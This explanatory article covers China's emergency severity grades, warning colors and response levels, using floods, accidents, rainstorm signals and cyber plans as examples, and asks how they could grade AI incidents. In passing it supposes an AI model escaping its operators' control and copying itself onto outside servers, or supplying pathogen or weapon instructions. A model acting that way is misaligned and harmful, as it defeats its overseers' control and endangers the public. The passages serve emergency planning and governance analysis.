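# China's four emergency severity grades and color-coded warnings, and how they could apply to AI events

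## The four severity grades and the four warning colors

China's emergency plans rank floods, mine explosions, epidemics and other emergencies in four severity grades: especially major (特别重大), major (重大), large (较大) and general (一般). When an emergency is expected, the authorities can announce a warning in one of four colors, which are, from most to least severe, red, orange, yellow and blue. Both scales have been in national law since 2007. They suit storms, industrial accidents and disease, but Chinese regulators and standards bodies have since applied the four grades to cyber incidents and, in 2025, to generative artificial intelligence (AI) services.

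### What counts as an emergency event

The definitions come from the Emergency Response Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed in August 2007 and revised in June 2024. Article 2 of the revised text, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), defines an emergency event as one that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious social harm, and requires emergency measures. An event can therefore qualify before it causes any harm. It must also fall into one of four categories: natural disasters, accidents, public health events or social safety events.

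The National Overall Emergency Response Plan (the national overall plan), which replaced a 2005 plan in February 2025 and governs all lower plans, describes what each category contains. The Central Committee of the Communist Party of China (CPC) and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued it as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. Natural disasters include floods, droughts, earthquakes and forest fires. Accidents include factory and transport accidents, oil spills, nuclear accidents and cybersecurity incidents. Public health events include epidemics, mass poisonings and unsafe food or drugs. The social safety category covers crime, terrorism, mass protests, ethnic and religious incidents, and financial events that threaten markets or social stability.

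Article 3 of the law sorts events into the four grades by the degree of social harm, the scope of impact and "other factors", but it sets no numerical thresholds. The State Council, or a department it chooses, writes the standards, so each kind of event can have its own. For public health emergencies such as epidemics, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发公共卫生事件应对法* (2025) assigns this task to the national health and disease control authorities. Most of the standards are based on deaths, economic loss and affected area.

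English translations of the four grades differ. The National People's Congress' bilingual *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007) uses "extremely serious, serious, major and ordinary", so "major" means the third grade (较大), not the second. A translation of the revised law, the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), uses "especially serious, serious, relatively serious and common". When two English accounts of the same event seem to conflict, only the Chinese terms are a safe guide to its grade.

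### Grade, color and response level

The response level is a third scale, separate from the grade and the color, and runs from Level I (the highest) to Level IV. News reports often confuse the three.

| Scale | Steps, from the top | What it ranks | Factors the law names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity grade | Especially major, major, large, general | The event | Degree of social harm, scope of impact, other factors (Article 3) |
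| Warning color | Red, orange, yellow, blue | An event that is imminent or has become more likely | Urgency, how the situation is developing, harm it may cause (Article 63) |
| Response level | I, II, III, IV | The government's own action | Nature and features of the event, harm it may cause, scope of impact (Article 71) |

As the last column shows, colors and response levels depend on the harm an event *may* cause. Article 3 does not use "may" when it defines the grade, and the English translation of the revised law points even more strongly to actual harm by referring to the degree of social harm "done". The law does not forbid a department from basing a grading standard on potential harm, but Article 3 does not require or encourage this.

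The law has included warning colors since its 2007 version, which China Daily's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) gives in English (Article 42). Each color brings legal duties, which the National People's Congress divided into two levels in the current text. After a blue or yellow warning, local governments must activate their emergency plans, step up monitoring, keep reassessing how likely and how severe the event is, and publish forecasts and safety advice (Article 66). After an orange or red warning, they must also take at least one heavier measure (Article 67). These measures, which officials can take on the basis of a forecast, include putting rescue teams on standby, bringing in supplies, guarding key facilities, evacuating people, and closing places that the event threatens.

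Part of the confusion arises because the law numbers the warnings one to four as well as coloring them, so "Level II" in a headline can mean an orange warning or a second-level response. The warning and response levels need not match. On August 10, 2026, the Ministry of Water Resources' information center renewed a blue flood alert, the lowest color, while the ministry kept a Level III response running in Zhejiang province and Level IV responses in ten other regions, according to Xinhua's *China activates flood emergency response for four regions* (2026).

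*China's 4-tier emergency response system*, an explainer from the state broadcaster CGTN, says that colors come before an event and response levels after it. This is roughly right, but the national overall plan also tells authorities to start a response once they judge that an event is about to happen. In June 2026, for example, the Ministry of Transport went to Level II on the day the weather agency issued an orange rain alert, before the forecast downpours had arrived, according to Xinhua's *China issues Level-II emergency response as storms lash multiple regions* (2026).

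### One typhoon on all three scales

Typhoon Maysak reached Guangxi, in southern China, in early July 2026. On July 6, the regional weather observatory kept a second-level (orange) rainstorm warning in force, and the regional flood authority ran a Level II response. That morning, the dam of a medium-sized reservoir gave way in Nanning, the regional capital. Nanning raised its own flood response to Level I, and from 4 p.m. the region also raised its response to Level I for Nanning and the neighboring city of Guigang. By evening the authorities knew of two deaths, according to Global Times' *Flood response upgrades to top level amid reservoir breach* (2026).

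National bodies set different response levels for the same storm. Xinhua's *China upgrades flood emergency response for Guangxi to Level II* (2026) reports that the national flood headquarters raised its response for Guangxi from Level III to Level II, while the national disaster relief commission, which looks after the people affected, opened its response at Level IV. The storm therefore had an orange warning and response levels of I, II and IV on a single day, because each level described one body's response rather than the severity of the storm.

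The harm took much longer to establish. Three days later, Global Times' *Guangxi death toll from Typhoon Maysak rises to 39* (2026) reported 39 dead and nine missing, with officials still using DNA tests to identify bodies. On August 21, after police in Nanning had gone door to door, the two cities announced 159 dead and 10 missing, according to Xinhua's *Typhoon-triggered flooding leaves 159 dead, 10 missing in south China's Guangxi* (2026). Anyone grading the event by deaths on the first evening would have known of only about one percent of the final toll. None of these reports gives a severity grade.

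The most recent flood with a published grade hit Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, in 2021. On July 20, the city's flood headquarters raised its response from Level IV to Level II at 11:00 and to Level I at 16:30, according to Zhengzhou Daily's *郑州全力以赴应对罕见特大暴雨汛情* (2021). The grade became public in January 2022, when the State Council approved its investigators' report, which called the flood an "extraordinarily serious natural disaster" (that is, especially major). By then the investigators had counted 398 people dead or missing across Henan and direct losses of 120.06 billion yuan, as reported in Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022).

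### What a grade decides

Officials cannot wait six months to learn who is in charge, so the national overall plan uses initial grading (初判), a provisional judgment that they make from the first available signs. If they judge an event especially major or major, the provincial authorities in principle take command. City authorities take command of a large event, and county authorities of a general one. When an event crosses administrative borders, the regions either work jointly or hand command to the authority above them. A government that cannot cope can call on the next level up. CGTN's explainer describes the response level as "dictating who is in charge", but under the plan the initial grade determines who takes command.

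Provinces command the response at both of the top two grades, so the grades differ mainly in Beijing's role. Under Article 19 of the law, the State Council, led by the premier, decides on the response to especially major events. It can set up a national command body or send a work team. The 2025 plan, issued by the CPC Central Committee and State Council, gives the Party leadership the same deciding role. It also allows a national body to take over command "when necessary", without tying that step to a grade.

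The grade also determines who investigates afterwards. Under rules that the State Council's general office issued in August 2025, summarized in Xinhua's *国务院办公厅印发《自然灾害调查评估暂行办法》* (2025), the State Council sends or authorizes the team for an especially major natural disaster, the province handles a major one, and local governments look into the rest as they see fit. But a central ministry can take over a major case if, for instance, the public doubts the official death toll or officials may have neglected their duties, so it is hard to infer a disaster's grade from who investigates it. Xinhua's *国务院成立广西六蓝水库“7·6”溃坝灾害调查评估组* (2026) reported on July 24 that the State Council had formed a team, led by the Ministry of Emergency Management, for the Guangxi reservoir breach. This is consistent with the top grade but does not prove it.

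The boundary between general and large events matters most to companies because Article 96 of the law penalizes an organization whose failure to take required precautions leads to an event graded large or above. The authorities can order it to stop business, suspend or revoke its licenses, and fine it 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in the most serious cases. Under Article 103, an especially major event that ordinary emergency measures cannot contain can lead to a formal state of emergency.

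The drafters evidently saw that a grade can lag behind a fast-moving event, and two rules make the official response less dependent on it. Local authorities must immediately report any event that could grow into a major or especially major one, regardless of how the grading standards would currently classify it. For extreme events with low probability and high risk, the national overall plan calls on governments to raise the response level "decisively" (果断提级响应). Neither rule changes the grade, and both depend on an official recognizing the danger early.

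### Where AI fits in

How officials classify an event determines whether it gets a grade under Article 3, which covers only natural disasters, accidents and public health events. The national overall plan leaves the grading of social safety events to separate rules. The article on warning colors also omits these events. When one is imminent or under way, the law requires local governments to report upward (Article 69) but prescribes no color. Local rules can go further. The Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) allows officials to issue warnings for social safety events by reference to its ordinary four-color procedure.

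Cyber incidents are graded because the national overall plan lists cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents among the accidents. The plan makes the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, China's internet regulator, responsible for coordinating the response to them. If an AI system leaked personal records, the leak would probably be treated as an accident too. If the same system set off a run on a bank, officials could reasonably classify the run as a financial event, and therefore as a social safety incident. The Ministry of Public Security would then coordinate the response, and the incident would not receive an Article 3 grade.

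The plan mentions AI security (人工智能安全) once, in section 3.2.1, on monitoring. It comes at the end of a long list of things for authorities to monitor for early signs of a possible emergency, after unusual financial movements and network data security. AI security is not among the event types in section 1.3.

Some commentary has made more of this than the wording supports. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, describes the plan as listing AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks "as a potential national disaster". Earthquakes are indeed in the monitoring list, but so are traffic conditions and the movement of people, which nobody would call types of disaster. The reading in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organization,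 is closer to the text: it places AI in the section on risks that require monitoring. (Its translation has "AI safety"; the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security.)

The plan's list of accidents is open-ended, so it can cover AI events. But they have no category of their own, and the nearest one may fit poorly. The Strategist makes this point about Australia's arrangements, and it applies to China too. A model can escape its operators' control and copy itself without any outsider breaking in, and a framework for compromised systems brings in the wrong experts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a more specific Chinese document below the level of the plan, a guide for generative AI services with its own four severity levels.

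Timing is a harder problem, because most severity grades count harm already done. That is tolerable for a flood, because everyone can see the water and rescuers work from response levels while the count goes on. An AI event may give no such sign. If a model has copied itself onto servers its developer does not control, or is providing usable instructions for making a pathogen, there may be no victims for weeks, which is when cutting off servers or withdrawing the model would do the most good. A grade based on deaths and financial losses would put such an event at the bottom of the scale, or nowhere on it, and in principle leave a county government in command. This fits poorly with the government's own aims, which include a faster shift toward "pre-emptive prevention", according to the State Council's summary of a June 2026 emergency management plan. To grade an AI event in time, officials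 would need some measure of how far and how fast it could spread, and a reason to trust that measure before anyone has been hurt.

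## How deaths, losses and affected area set the grade

China grades workplace accidents purely by numbers, under Article 3 of the State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (Order 493, 2007). Officials compare the number of deaths, the number of people seriously injured (including those with acute industrial poisoning) and the direct economic loss each with fixed thresholds.

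| Severity grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct economic loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 million to under 100 million |
| Large | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 million to under 50 million |
| General | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million |

A figure that falls exactly on a threshold counts toward the higher grade, so a tenth death makes an accident major.

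### The highest result wins

Any one measure is enough, because Order 493 joins the three with "or". An accident can therefore fit the definitions of two or three grades at once. The State Council wrote no explicit tie-breaking rule, but it attached one investigating authority and one range of fines to each grade, so every accident needs a single grade. The natural reading is that the highest result wins. If general counts as 1, large as 2, major as 3 and especially major as 4, the rule is:

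grade = max(grade by deaths, grade by serious injuries, grade by direct loss)

Suppose a factory fire kills 9 people, seriously injures 40 and causes 60 million yuan of direct loss. The deaths and injuries each score 2 (large), while the loss scores 3 (major). The highest score sets the grade, so the fire is a major accident. If the loss had been 45 million yuan, it would have been a large one.

An accident receives the highest grade it reaches on any single measure, and harms on different measures are not added together. An accident with 29 deaths, 99 serious injuries and a loss of 99 million yuan falls just short of the top grade on all three measures, so it is graded major. A warehouse fire that hurts nobody but causes a loss of 50 million yuan is also graded major.

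The thresholds also roughly equate casualties with money. The three grade thresholds are 100, 50 and 10 for both serious injuries and losses in millions of yuan, so one serious injury counts as much as 1 million yuan. A death counts as much as 3.3 million yuan at the top and bottom thresholds and 5 million at the middle one. The loss thresholds are not adjusted for inflation, so the same physical damage can reach a higher grade as prices rise.

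An accident's grade determines how high in the government it must be reported. The head of the company has one hour to tell the county authorities. The report then moves up one level at a time, with up to two hours for each step. General accidents are reported up to the city, large ones to the province, and major or especially major ones to the central work safety authority. News of the worst accidents can therefore take seven hours to reach Beijing, although officials may skip levels when necessary.

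The level of government that investigates an accident rises with its grade, from the county for a general accident to the State Council, or a department it authorizes, for an especially major one. If a general accident caused no casualties, the county can let the company involved investigate it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the system's developer would often investigate an event that had no victims.

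### Evacuations, water supplies and borders

Order 493 does not cover pollution, accidents at nuclear facilities or accidents in defense research. In 2014, the State Council's general office issued the National Environmental Emergency Response Plan, which covers pollution and radiation. Its thresholds for deaths and for people poisoned or seriously injured are the same as those for workplace accidents. Its thresholds for financial loss are lower for the grades below the top one, and it adds several measures of disruption and affected area.

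| Severity grade | People evacuated | Direct economic loss (yuan) | Central drinking water intake cut off | Borders crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 50,000 or more | 100 million or more | Prefecture-level city or larger | National border, with major impact |
| Major | 10,000 to 49,999 | 20 million to under 100 million | County-level city | Provincial |
| Large | 5,000 to 9,999 | 5 million to under 20 million | Township | Prefecture-level city |
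| General | Under 5,000 | Under 5 million | No criterion | County, with a dispute that affects groups of residents |

In this plan the drafters spelled out that meeting any one criterion is enough for each of the four grades.

A chemical leak that forces 50,000 people from their homes is especially major, the top grade, even if all of them return unharmed. Officials evacuate people they believe are in danger, so the number of evacuees gives a rough estimate, within hours, of how many people the leak could hurt. But this also means that officials' decisions can change the grade. Evacuating 60,000 people as a precaution puts the leak in the top grade, while evacuating only 4,000 can keep it in the bottom one.

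The water criterion is based on the loss of a service. Pollution that shuts a large city's central drinking water intake is an especially major event even if no one falls ill. The cyber thresholds similarly use hours of outage and the number of people affected.

The plan measures affected area by administrative borders, not square kilometers. A spill that affects two provinces is graded major, while one of the same length on a river inside a single province may only be graded large. This makes some sense for rivers, since every border adds another government to the response. It would work badly for software, because someone can copy an AI model to rented servers in several provinces and countries within minutes. A border rule would therefore give a trivial online event the same high grade as a dangerous one.

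Two other criteria cover permanent or potential damage. An event is especially major if it wipes out a nationally protected species in a region or destroys the region's ecological function. The theft or loss of a radioactive source in Class I or II, the most dangerous classes, is major even if nobody has come near the source since, and especially major if it leads to severe contamination over a wide area. The major grade depends on the harm the source could do, an approach that Chinese earthquake and disease plans take further.

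Governments still use the 2014 thresholds. Shanghai's environment bureau kept the existing grades when it wrote a new city plan in mid-2025, while a revised national plan was out for consultation. In February 2026, the Chongqing High-tech Zone still based its own plan on the national plan, using the national plan's old name.

Not every government uses the thresholds in the table. One local government's grading annex, based on national rules for reporting environmental emergencies, sets the threshold for the top grade, especially major, at 10 deaths instead of 30, and for major at 3 instead of 10. A toxic leak that killed 12 people would be especially major on that scale but major under the 2014 plan. These thresholds are conventions for when to involve a higher level of government, so a government that wants to hear about emergencies earlier can lower them.

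### Where officials can use judgment

Some criteria contain no numbers. The radiation criteria in the 2014 plan distinguish contamination over a "wide", "fairly wide" or "small" area without giving sizes. In the local annex, a leak or explosion of dangerous chemicals is graded major if it happens near homes, a hospital or a school, regardless of the toll.

An older national plan for workplace disasters, which the government wrote under the 2005 overall plan, defines especially major accidents to include those that endanger 30 or more lives or require the urgent relocation of 100,000 people. If an explosion traps 30 miners underground, this plan puts the accident in the top grade even while all of them are still alive. Under Order 493, the same accident would be graded general until three of them died, unless injuries or losses raised the grade sooner. The workplace plan also brings in national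 authorities, without assigning a grade, when an accident exceeds a province's capacity to respond, crosses provincial borders, involves several industries, or needs to be handled by the State Council's work safety committee.

Order 493 has its own exceptions. The work safety authority may write supplementary grading standards together with other departments. Under Article 44, the State Council or a local government can order an investigation of an accident that hurt nobody but had a "vile social impact" (社会影响恶劣). The article does not give such an accident a grade.

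Clauses like these could apply to an AI event that has no victims. "Endangers 30 or more lives" would be the most useful of them, since it covers danger and still sets a numerical threshold. But lives endangered by a model's possible future behavior are harder to count than trapped miners, and two experts could look at the same logs and give estimates of zero and a million.

Shanghai's 2025 draft plan deals with the problem by separating the grade from the decision to act. According to the environment bureau's drafting note, the city's 2016 plan had numerical triggers for each response level, including 10 deaths, 1,000 evacuees or a possible loss of 20 million yuan for Level I. The new draft keeps the numerical grades in an annex but replaces the response triggers with rules on who decides. For Level I, the environment bureau proposes the response and the head of the city's emergency committee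 approves it. The draft also repeats the national overall plan's instruction to raise the response quickly for extreme events.

### How a grade changes as the toll rises

A grade based on deaths can change after the event, because injured people die and rescuers find bodies. Under Article 13 of Order 493, those responsible for reporting must update the casualty count if it changes within 30 days of the accident, or within seven days for road accidents and fires. If the new count moves the accident into a grade that a higher level of government should investigate, Article 20 allows that government to form a new investigation team.

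Suppose a mine explosion on May 1 kills eight people. The accident is graded large, and the city investigates. On May 12, two of the injured die in hospital. The toll is now 10, so the accident is regraded major and the province can take over. If the tenth death came on June 10 instead, Article 20's rule on changed grades would no longer apply. The province could still take over, because a higher government may do so in any investigation when it thinks this necessary, but the new death alone would not be grounds for it.

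In the factory fire described earlier, a tenth death would change nothing, since the loss had already made that accident major.

The 30-day rule covers casualties but not financial losses. The first report contains only a preliminary estimate of the direct loss. Investigators then have 60 days to deliver their findings, not counting time spent on technical tests. The government in charge can extend this deadline by another 60 days. A grade that depends on the loss can therefore stay provisional for four months or more.

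A short period for revising the death count is reasonable for explosions and collapsed buildings, where most deaths occur within days. It is much less suitable for harm that starts slowly. If a company's AI system gives weapon instructions to someone who needs three months to build the weapon, the death count will still be zero when the revision period closes on day 30.

The environmental plan instead has officials make an initial grading in the early hours and start the response at the matching level, with Level I for especially major events, Level II for major ones, and so on. They can later raise or lower the level depending on the losses and how the event is developing. They can also start at a higher level if the event happens in a sensitive place or at a sensitive time.

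### What the formula leaves out

Anyone with a casualty list and a reliable estimate of the loss can easily work out the grade under the maximum rule, and inspectors who agree on the facts will reach the same result. A company that wants a lower grade has to dispute the figures, which is harder than disputing an opinion.

But the formula has no term for probability, even though Article 12 of Order 493 requires the first report on an accident to include the number of people it may kill or injure, as well as the number it already has. Article 3 grades the accident only by the harm it has caused. A damaged storage tank with a one in ten chance of exploding and killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, more than three times the top threshold. If the tank has so far caused only minor repair costs, the accident is graded general. If it has caused no injury or loss, the order does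 not apply, because Article 2 limits it to accidents that have caused one or the other.

The formula also leaves out how fast the harm is growing. Suppose a spreading hazard has killed one person by the end of the first day, and the total doubles every day after that. On day two, with two people dead, the hazard is graded general, the same grade as a finished accident that killed two people. It becomes large on day three, with 4 deaths, major on day five, with 16, and especially major on day six, with 32. A hazard that spreads through software could grow even faster, because software can copy itself in far less than a day.

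The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone can undo the damage. Developers can withdraw a faulty chatbot in minutes, but they cannot recall a dangerous model's weights (the file of numbers that makes it work) once other people have downloaded them. If neither event has yet hurt anyone or cost anything, both score zero on every measure. The environmental plan's criteria on species and ecological function do cover irreversible damage, but only after it has happened.

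Chinese officials have a partial remedy in the category of *shexian* (涉险) incidents, which are events that put people in danger, roughly "near-misses" in English. Under the work safety authorities' reporting measures, a company must report a "large" near-miss within an hour, as it would an accident. The goals of the State Council's June 2026 emergency management plan, as summarized by Xinhua, are to "resolutely curb" major and especially major accidents and to "effectively prevent" major near-misses and large accidents. Since "large" and "major" are the same Chinese words as in the severity grades, a second scale for danger without harm already exists in outline. The plan's wording suggests that a near-miss ranks about one step below an accident of the same name. Regulators could use this scale for AI events if they could agree on what counts as a near-miss.

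### Death ceilings and false numbers

Numerical limits also give people a reason to misreport. The best evidence comes from *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017), a study of a safety program that China began in 2004. The program gave each province "death ceilings" for different categories of accident, and exceeding a ceiling hurt the promotion prospects of the officials responsible.

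Fisman and Wang compared the number of deaths that provinces reported in each category with the ceiling for that category. Officials can make mines and roads safer, but they cannot control accidents precisely enough to keep deaths just below a chosen number. If every province reported honestly, reported deaths should fall slightly above the ceiling about as often as slightly below it. Instead, the economists found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category, which they call "suggestive of manipulation".

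False reporting is the more plausible explanation for much of the break, because safety efforts would have to be remarkably precise to produce a sharp break in every category. Still, the break does not prove that officials hid deaths. A province close to its limit might close dangerous mines for the rest of the year, which would save lives and also keep the total below the ceiling.

The ceilings applied to a province's total, whereas severity grades apply to single accidents, so the study does not show that reports cluster at 9 or 29 deaths. But the incentives are similar, because an extra death that crosses a threshold brings in a more senior investigator and a higher fine, and can threaten local leaders' careers. Under the State Council's Order 302 of 2001, local leaders who neglected their duties or bore leadership responsibility face discipline or prosecution over the most serious accidents.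 Rules that Xinhua published in August 2026 hold local Party and government leaders responsible when a serious pollution event happens in their area, in the worst cases even after they retire.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to imagine being the safety inspector who receives them. The inspector may make things safer, manipulate the measure, or do both. For AI events, the developer would often be in the inspector's position, and it may hold the only complete record of what its system did. A threshold based on the number of copied models or affected users would reward a developer for not investigating thoroughly.

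### The case for keeping numbers

The program may well have saved lives. Fisman and Wang found larger declines in accidental deaths in provinces that also gave safety incentives to municipal officials. Some of that decline could come from underreporting, but they interpret the result as a sign that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other.

Their study also supports using numbers, because the two economists could detect the manipulation only by comparing reports with a known limit. If provincial leaders had been told to keep accidents at an "acceptable" level, they would have had the same reasons to play down bad news, but there would have been no break in the data to reveal it. Relatives, hospitals and journalists can also challenge a death toll more easily than they can challenge an official's impression of how serious an event was.

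The government has tried to make falsifying numbers riskier and harder. Under the 2007 text of Order 493, a company that conceals an accident or lies about it faces a fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan, far more than the 200,000 to 500,000 yuan for being responsible for a large accident. Hiding a tenth death to avoid the major grade therefore makes financial sense only if the company is fairly sure that nobody will find out. The August 2026 environmental rules also punish leaders who order others to falsify monitoring data.

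In 2015, the office of the State Council's work safety committee admitted that accident statistics were slow and inaccurate, partly because each level of government collected them and passed them upward. From January 2016, county officials entered accidents directly into a national online system. This gives cities and provinces less opportunity to adjust a figure before it reaches Beijing, but it does not prevent counties from entering false figures.

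The maximum rule makes it somewhat harder to understate a grade, because an official has to lower every measure that supports it. In the factory fire, hiding deaths would not change the grade, because the 60 million yuan loss would still make the accident major. An accident that qualifies on deaths, injuries and loss is even harder to disguise, because hospitals, insurers and the families of the dead could all contradict the false figures.

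## How a warning color is chosen before an event

Under Article 63 of the Emergency Response Law, a warning color depends on how urgent the situation is, how it is developing, and what harm may follow. These factors reflect both the probability of harm and how fast it grows, which the accident thresholds do not measure.

Suppose heavy rain is filling a reservoir. The water is one meter below the top of the dam and rising by 10 centimeters an hour, so the urgency is set by the ten hours left before it spills over. If the water starts rising by 20 centimeters an hour, the trend has worsened and only five hours remain. The possible harm depends on whether 20 farmhouses or a city of a million people lie downstream. The law has no rule for weighing urgency, trend and possible harm against each other. As with severity grades, the State Council or a department it chooses sets the detailed standards.

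### Rainstorm signals

Weather officials have done the most to turn these factors into numbers. The older rainstorm criteria, which Inner Mongolia adopted in rules that took effect in 2011, are based on how much rain falls in a fixed number of hours. Shanghai's newer scale sets two rainfall thresholds for each color, one for one hour and one for six hours, and meeting either is enough.

| Warning color | Older criteria | Average rate under the older criteria | Shanghai, one hour | Shanghai, six hours |
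|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 50 mm in 12 hours | 4 mm an hour | 35 mm | 50 mm |
| Yellow | 50 mm in 6 hours | 8 mm an hour | 50 mm | 80 mm |
| Orange | 50 mm in 3 hours | 17 mm an hour | 80 mm | 100 mm |
| Red | 100 mm in 3 hours | 33 mm an hour | 100 mm | 150 mm |

In the older criteria, blue, yellow and orange all stand for 50 mm of rain, but over different lengths of time, so the color mainly shows how fast the rain is falling. It also shows roughly how much time people have, because a blue signal can cover rain that will build up over the next 12 hours, while a red one covers only the next three.

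The older criteria can miss a short, violent downpour. If 45 mm falls in an hour and the rain then stops, the total never reaches the 50 mm needed for a signal, although the drains may already have overflowed. The same hour of rain triggers a blue signal on Shanghai's scale. The China Meteorological Administration, the national weather service, therefore added hourly intensity to its standard in 2022, according to Xinhua's *China includes hourly rain intensity into rainstorm warning signal standard* (2022). The agency told local weather departments to fit the criteria to their own climates and began trials in seven provinces.

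As a result, rainfall thresholds for warnings now vary from place to place. Chen's *Revised school and work rules under extreme weather in force* gives Shanghai's red thresholds as 100 mm in one hour or 150 mm in six. Other cities still use the older thresholds. Huanqiu's *关键一夜!郑州发布暴雨红色预警!* (2025) reported that Zhengzhou issued a red signal in June 2025 after more than 100 mm fell in three hours in its airport district. The Sichuan provincial government (四川省人民政府) also varies the thresholds within the province. One step of its scale requires 50 mm in three hours or 40 mm in one hour in the Sichuan basin, but only 25 mm in three hours or 20 mm in one hour in most of the mountainous west, where less rain can cause a disaster.

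Shenzhen sets warning thresholds for individual neighborhoods. The Shenzhen Meteorological Bureau's *深圳市气象灾害风险预警工作指引（2026年版）* (2026) puts the threshold for street flooding at 30 mm of rain in half an hour in Futian subdistrict, which has an underpass that floods easily, and at 40 mm in nearby Huaqiangbei. The city revised the figures after checking them against the previous year's damage. Officials set these rainfall thresholds by looking at what similar rain has done before.

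Some signals depend on rain that has already fallen. Under the rules of the Guangdong provincial government (广东省人民政府), a red rainstorm signal means that at least 100 mm has fallen in the past three hours and that the rain will continue. Waiting for the rain to fall makes false alarms less likely but leaves people less time to prepare. To give people more time, the flood and weather offices in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, adopted a procedure in 2023 for preparing a red signal early. Forecasters get the signal ready when a yellow or higher one is in force, a rain gauge has recorded more than 50 mm, with about 15 mm of that in the last ten minutes, and the radar shows an intense storm that is hardly moving. Fifteen millimeters in ten minutes is a rate of 90 mm an hour, so forecasters can start preparing before the total reaches the threshold for red.

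### From monitoring to cancellation

Before a warning color is chosen, local governments must collect information about possible emergencies. The law requires counties to appoint people in villages and neighborhoods to report signs of trouble. Anyone else who notices something unusual that could lead to an emergency must also report it. Under Article 62, local governments then assess how likely an event is and what effects it could have, calling in experts if necessary. If a major or especially major event seems possible, they must alert the government above them, the local garrison, and any neighboring areas at risk.

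Once an event is imminent or has become more likely, governments at county level or above issue the warning and declare that the area has entered a warning period. Under the national overall plan, they can also authorize a department or an emergency command body to do this. Local observatories usually issue weather warnings. Under the Shanghai Municipal Government's rules of May 2026, the city observatory issues signals for the whole city and for seven central districts that have no weather bureau, while the other districts' observatories issue their own. Nobody else may publish a weather signal or anything easily mistaken for one, and broadcasters must air a new signal within 15 minutes.

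The warning must include the type of event, the color, the starting time, the area at risk and the precautions to take. Under the national overall plan, officials are to knock on doors or sound gongs and whistles to reach people who may miss a phone alert, for example at night or in remote villages. Governments also monitor the situation more closely and, at orange or red, take heavier measures such as evacuation. They must watch the supply and prices of important goods too, since a warning can itself set off panic buying.

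The government that issued the warning must adjust the color and publish it again as the situation develops (Article 70). For example, the observatory in Tianmen, a city in Hubei province, raised its rainstorm signal to orange at 1:02 a.m. on May 18, 2026. One town had received 55.6 mm of rain in three hours, and forecasters expected totals of 80 to 120 mm in some places by late morning, according to the notice carried by QWeather (2026).

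The government can issue a warning when an event becomes more likely, but it can cancel the warning only when facts show that the event cannot happen or that the danger has passed. It must then end the warning period immediately and lift the measures it has taken. Forecasters can show that the danger has passed when a storm moves out to sea. This would be much harder after someone leaked a dangerous AI model, because nobody could confirm that every copy was gone.

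The penalties also encourage officials to warn early. Under Article 95, officials face discipline if they fail to issue a warning on time and this causes damage. The article contains no penalty for a good-faith warning that turns out to be unnecessary.

### The same colors for cyber incidents and data leaks

The national cybersecurity incident plan of 2017 and the industry ministry's 2024 plan for data security both tie each color to the severity grade of the incident that might follow. Local governments have copied the cybersecurity plan's approach. Cangxi county in Sichuan cites the national plan as a basis for its own and uses the same four grades. Guangyuan, the city that administers Cangxi, has one set of instructions for red warnings, another for orange, and a third for both yellow and blue.

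| Warning color | Possible incident | Who issues it under the cyber plan | Who issues it under the data plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Especially major | National cyber emergency office | Industry ministry |
| Orange | Major | Province or ministry | Industry ministry |
| Yellow | Large | Province or ministry | Local industry regulator |
| Blue | General | Province or ministry | Local industry regulator |

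The national cyber emergency office also handles warnings of any color that concern several provinces or industries at once.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2024), in *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, lists five factors for choosing the color: urgency, the trend of development, the amount of data, knock-on effects and actual harm (现实危害). Although actual harm is on the list, it cannot be a precondition for a warning, because the ministry defines every color by an incident that has not yet happened.

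Suppose engineers find a flaw that would let anyone copy a telecom company's database of 120 million customers. Nobody has used it yet, so there is no incident to grade. But a leak of that size would count as especially major, so the ministry could issue a red warning. To do so, its data security office would need approval from the ministry's cybersecurity leadership group and would have to notify the national office that coordinates data security. If the engineers then found that the exposed database held only fake test records, the ministry would cancel the warning.

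After a yellow or blue warning, local regulators have the companies concerned collect information and monitor the risk more closely, and they ask experts to analyze it. A red or orange warning adds round-the-clock contact, emergency planning and technical teams on standby. These measures are milder than the evacuations and closures that the Emergency Response Law allows for the same colors. The ministry's list does not include ordering a system to be disconnected, but a warning notice must set out precautions and a deadline for dealing with the problem.

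A color based on a predicted grade is also harder to determine than one based on rain. A forecaster can read a rain gauge, but the ministry has to estimate how much data an attacker would take and what the consequences would be, so two offices could easily disagree. The plan addresses this through consultation between regulators, technical support bodies, experts and companies.

### When a warning is worth its cost

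Forecasters and economists use a simple rule, the cost-loss rule, to decide when to act on an uncertain forecast. Let *C* be the cost of taking precautions, *L* the loss that they would prevent, and *p* the probability of the event. Whoever takes the precautions pays *C* whether or not the event happens. Whoever does nothing loses *L* if it happens, so the average loss is *p* × *L*. Precautions make sense when

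*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a city can spend 20 million yuan to close its underpasses and low-lying schools, and the closures would prevent 100 million yuan of damage if a flood occurred. *C*/*L* is 0.2, so the city should act if the probability of a flood is above 20 percent. At 30 percent, the closures prevent an average loss of 30 million yuan, which is more than they cost. At 10 percent, they prevent an average loss of only 10 million, which is less than they cost.

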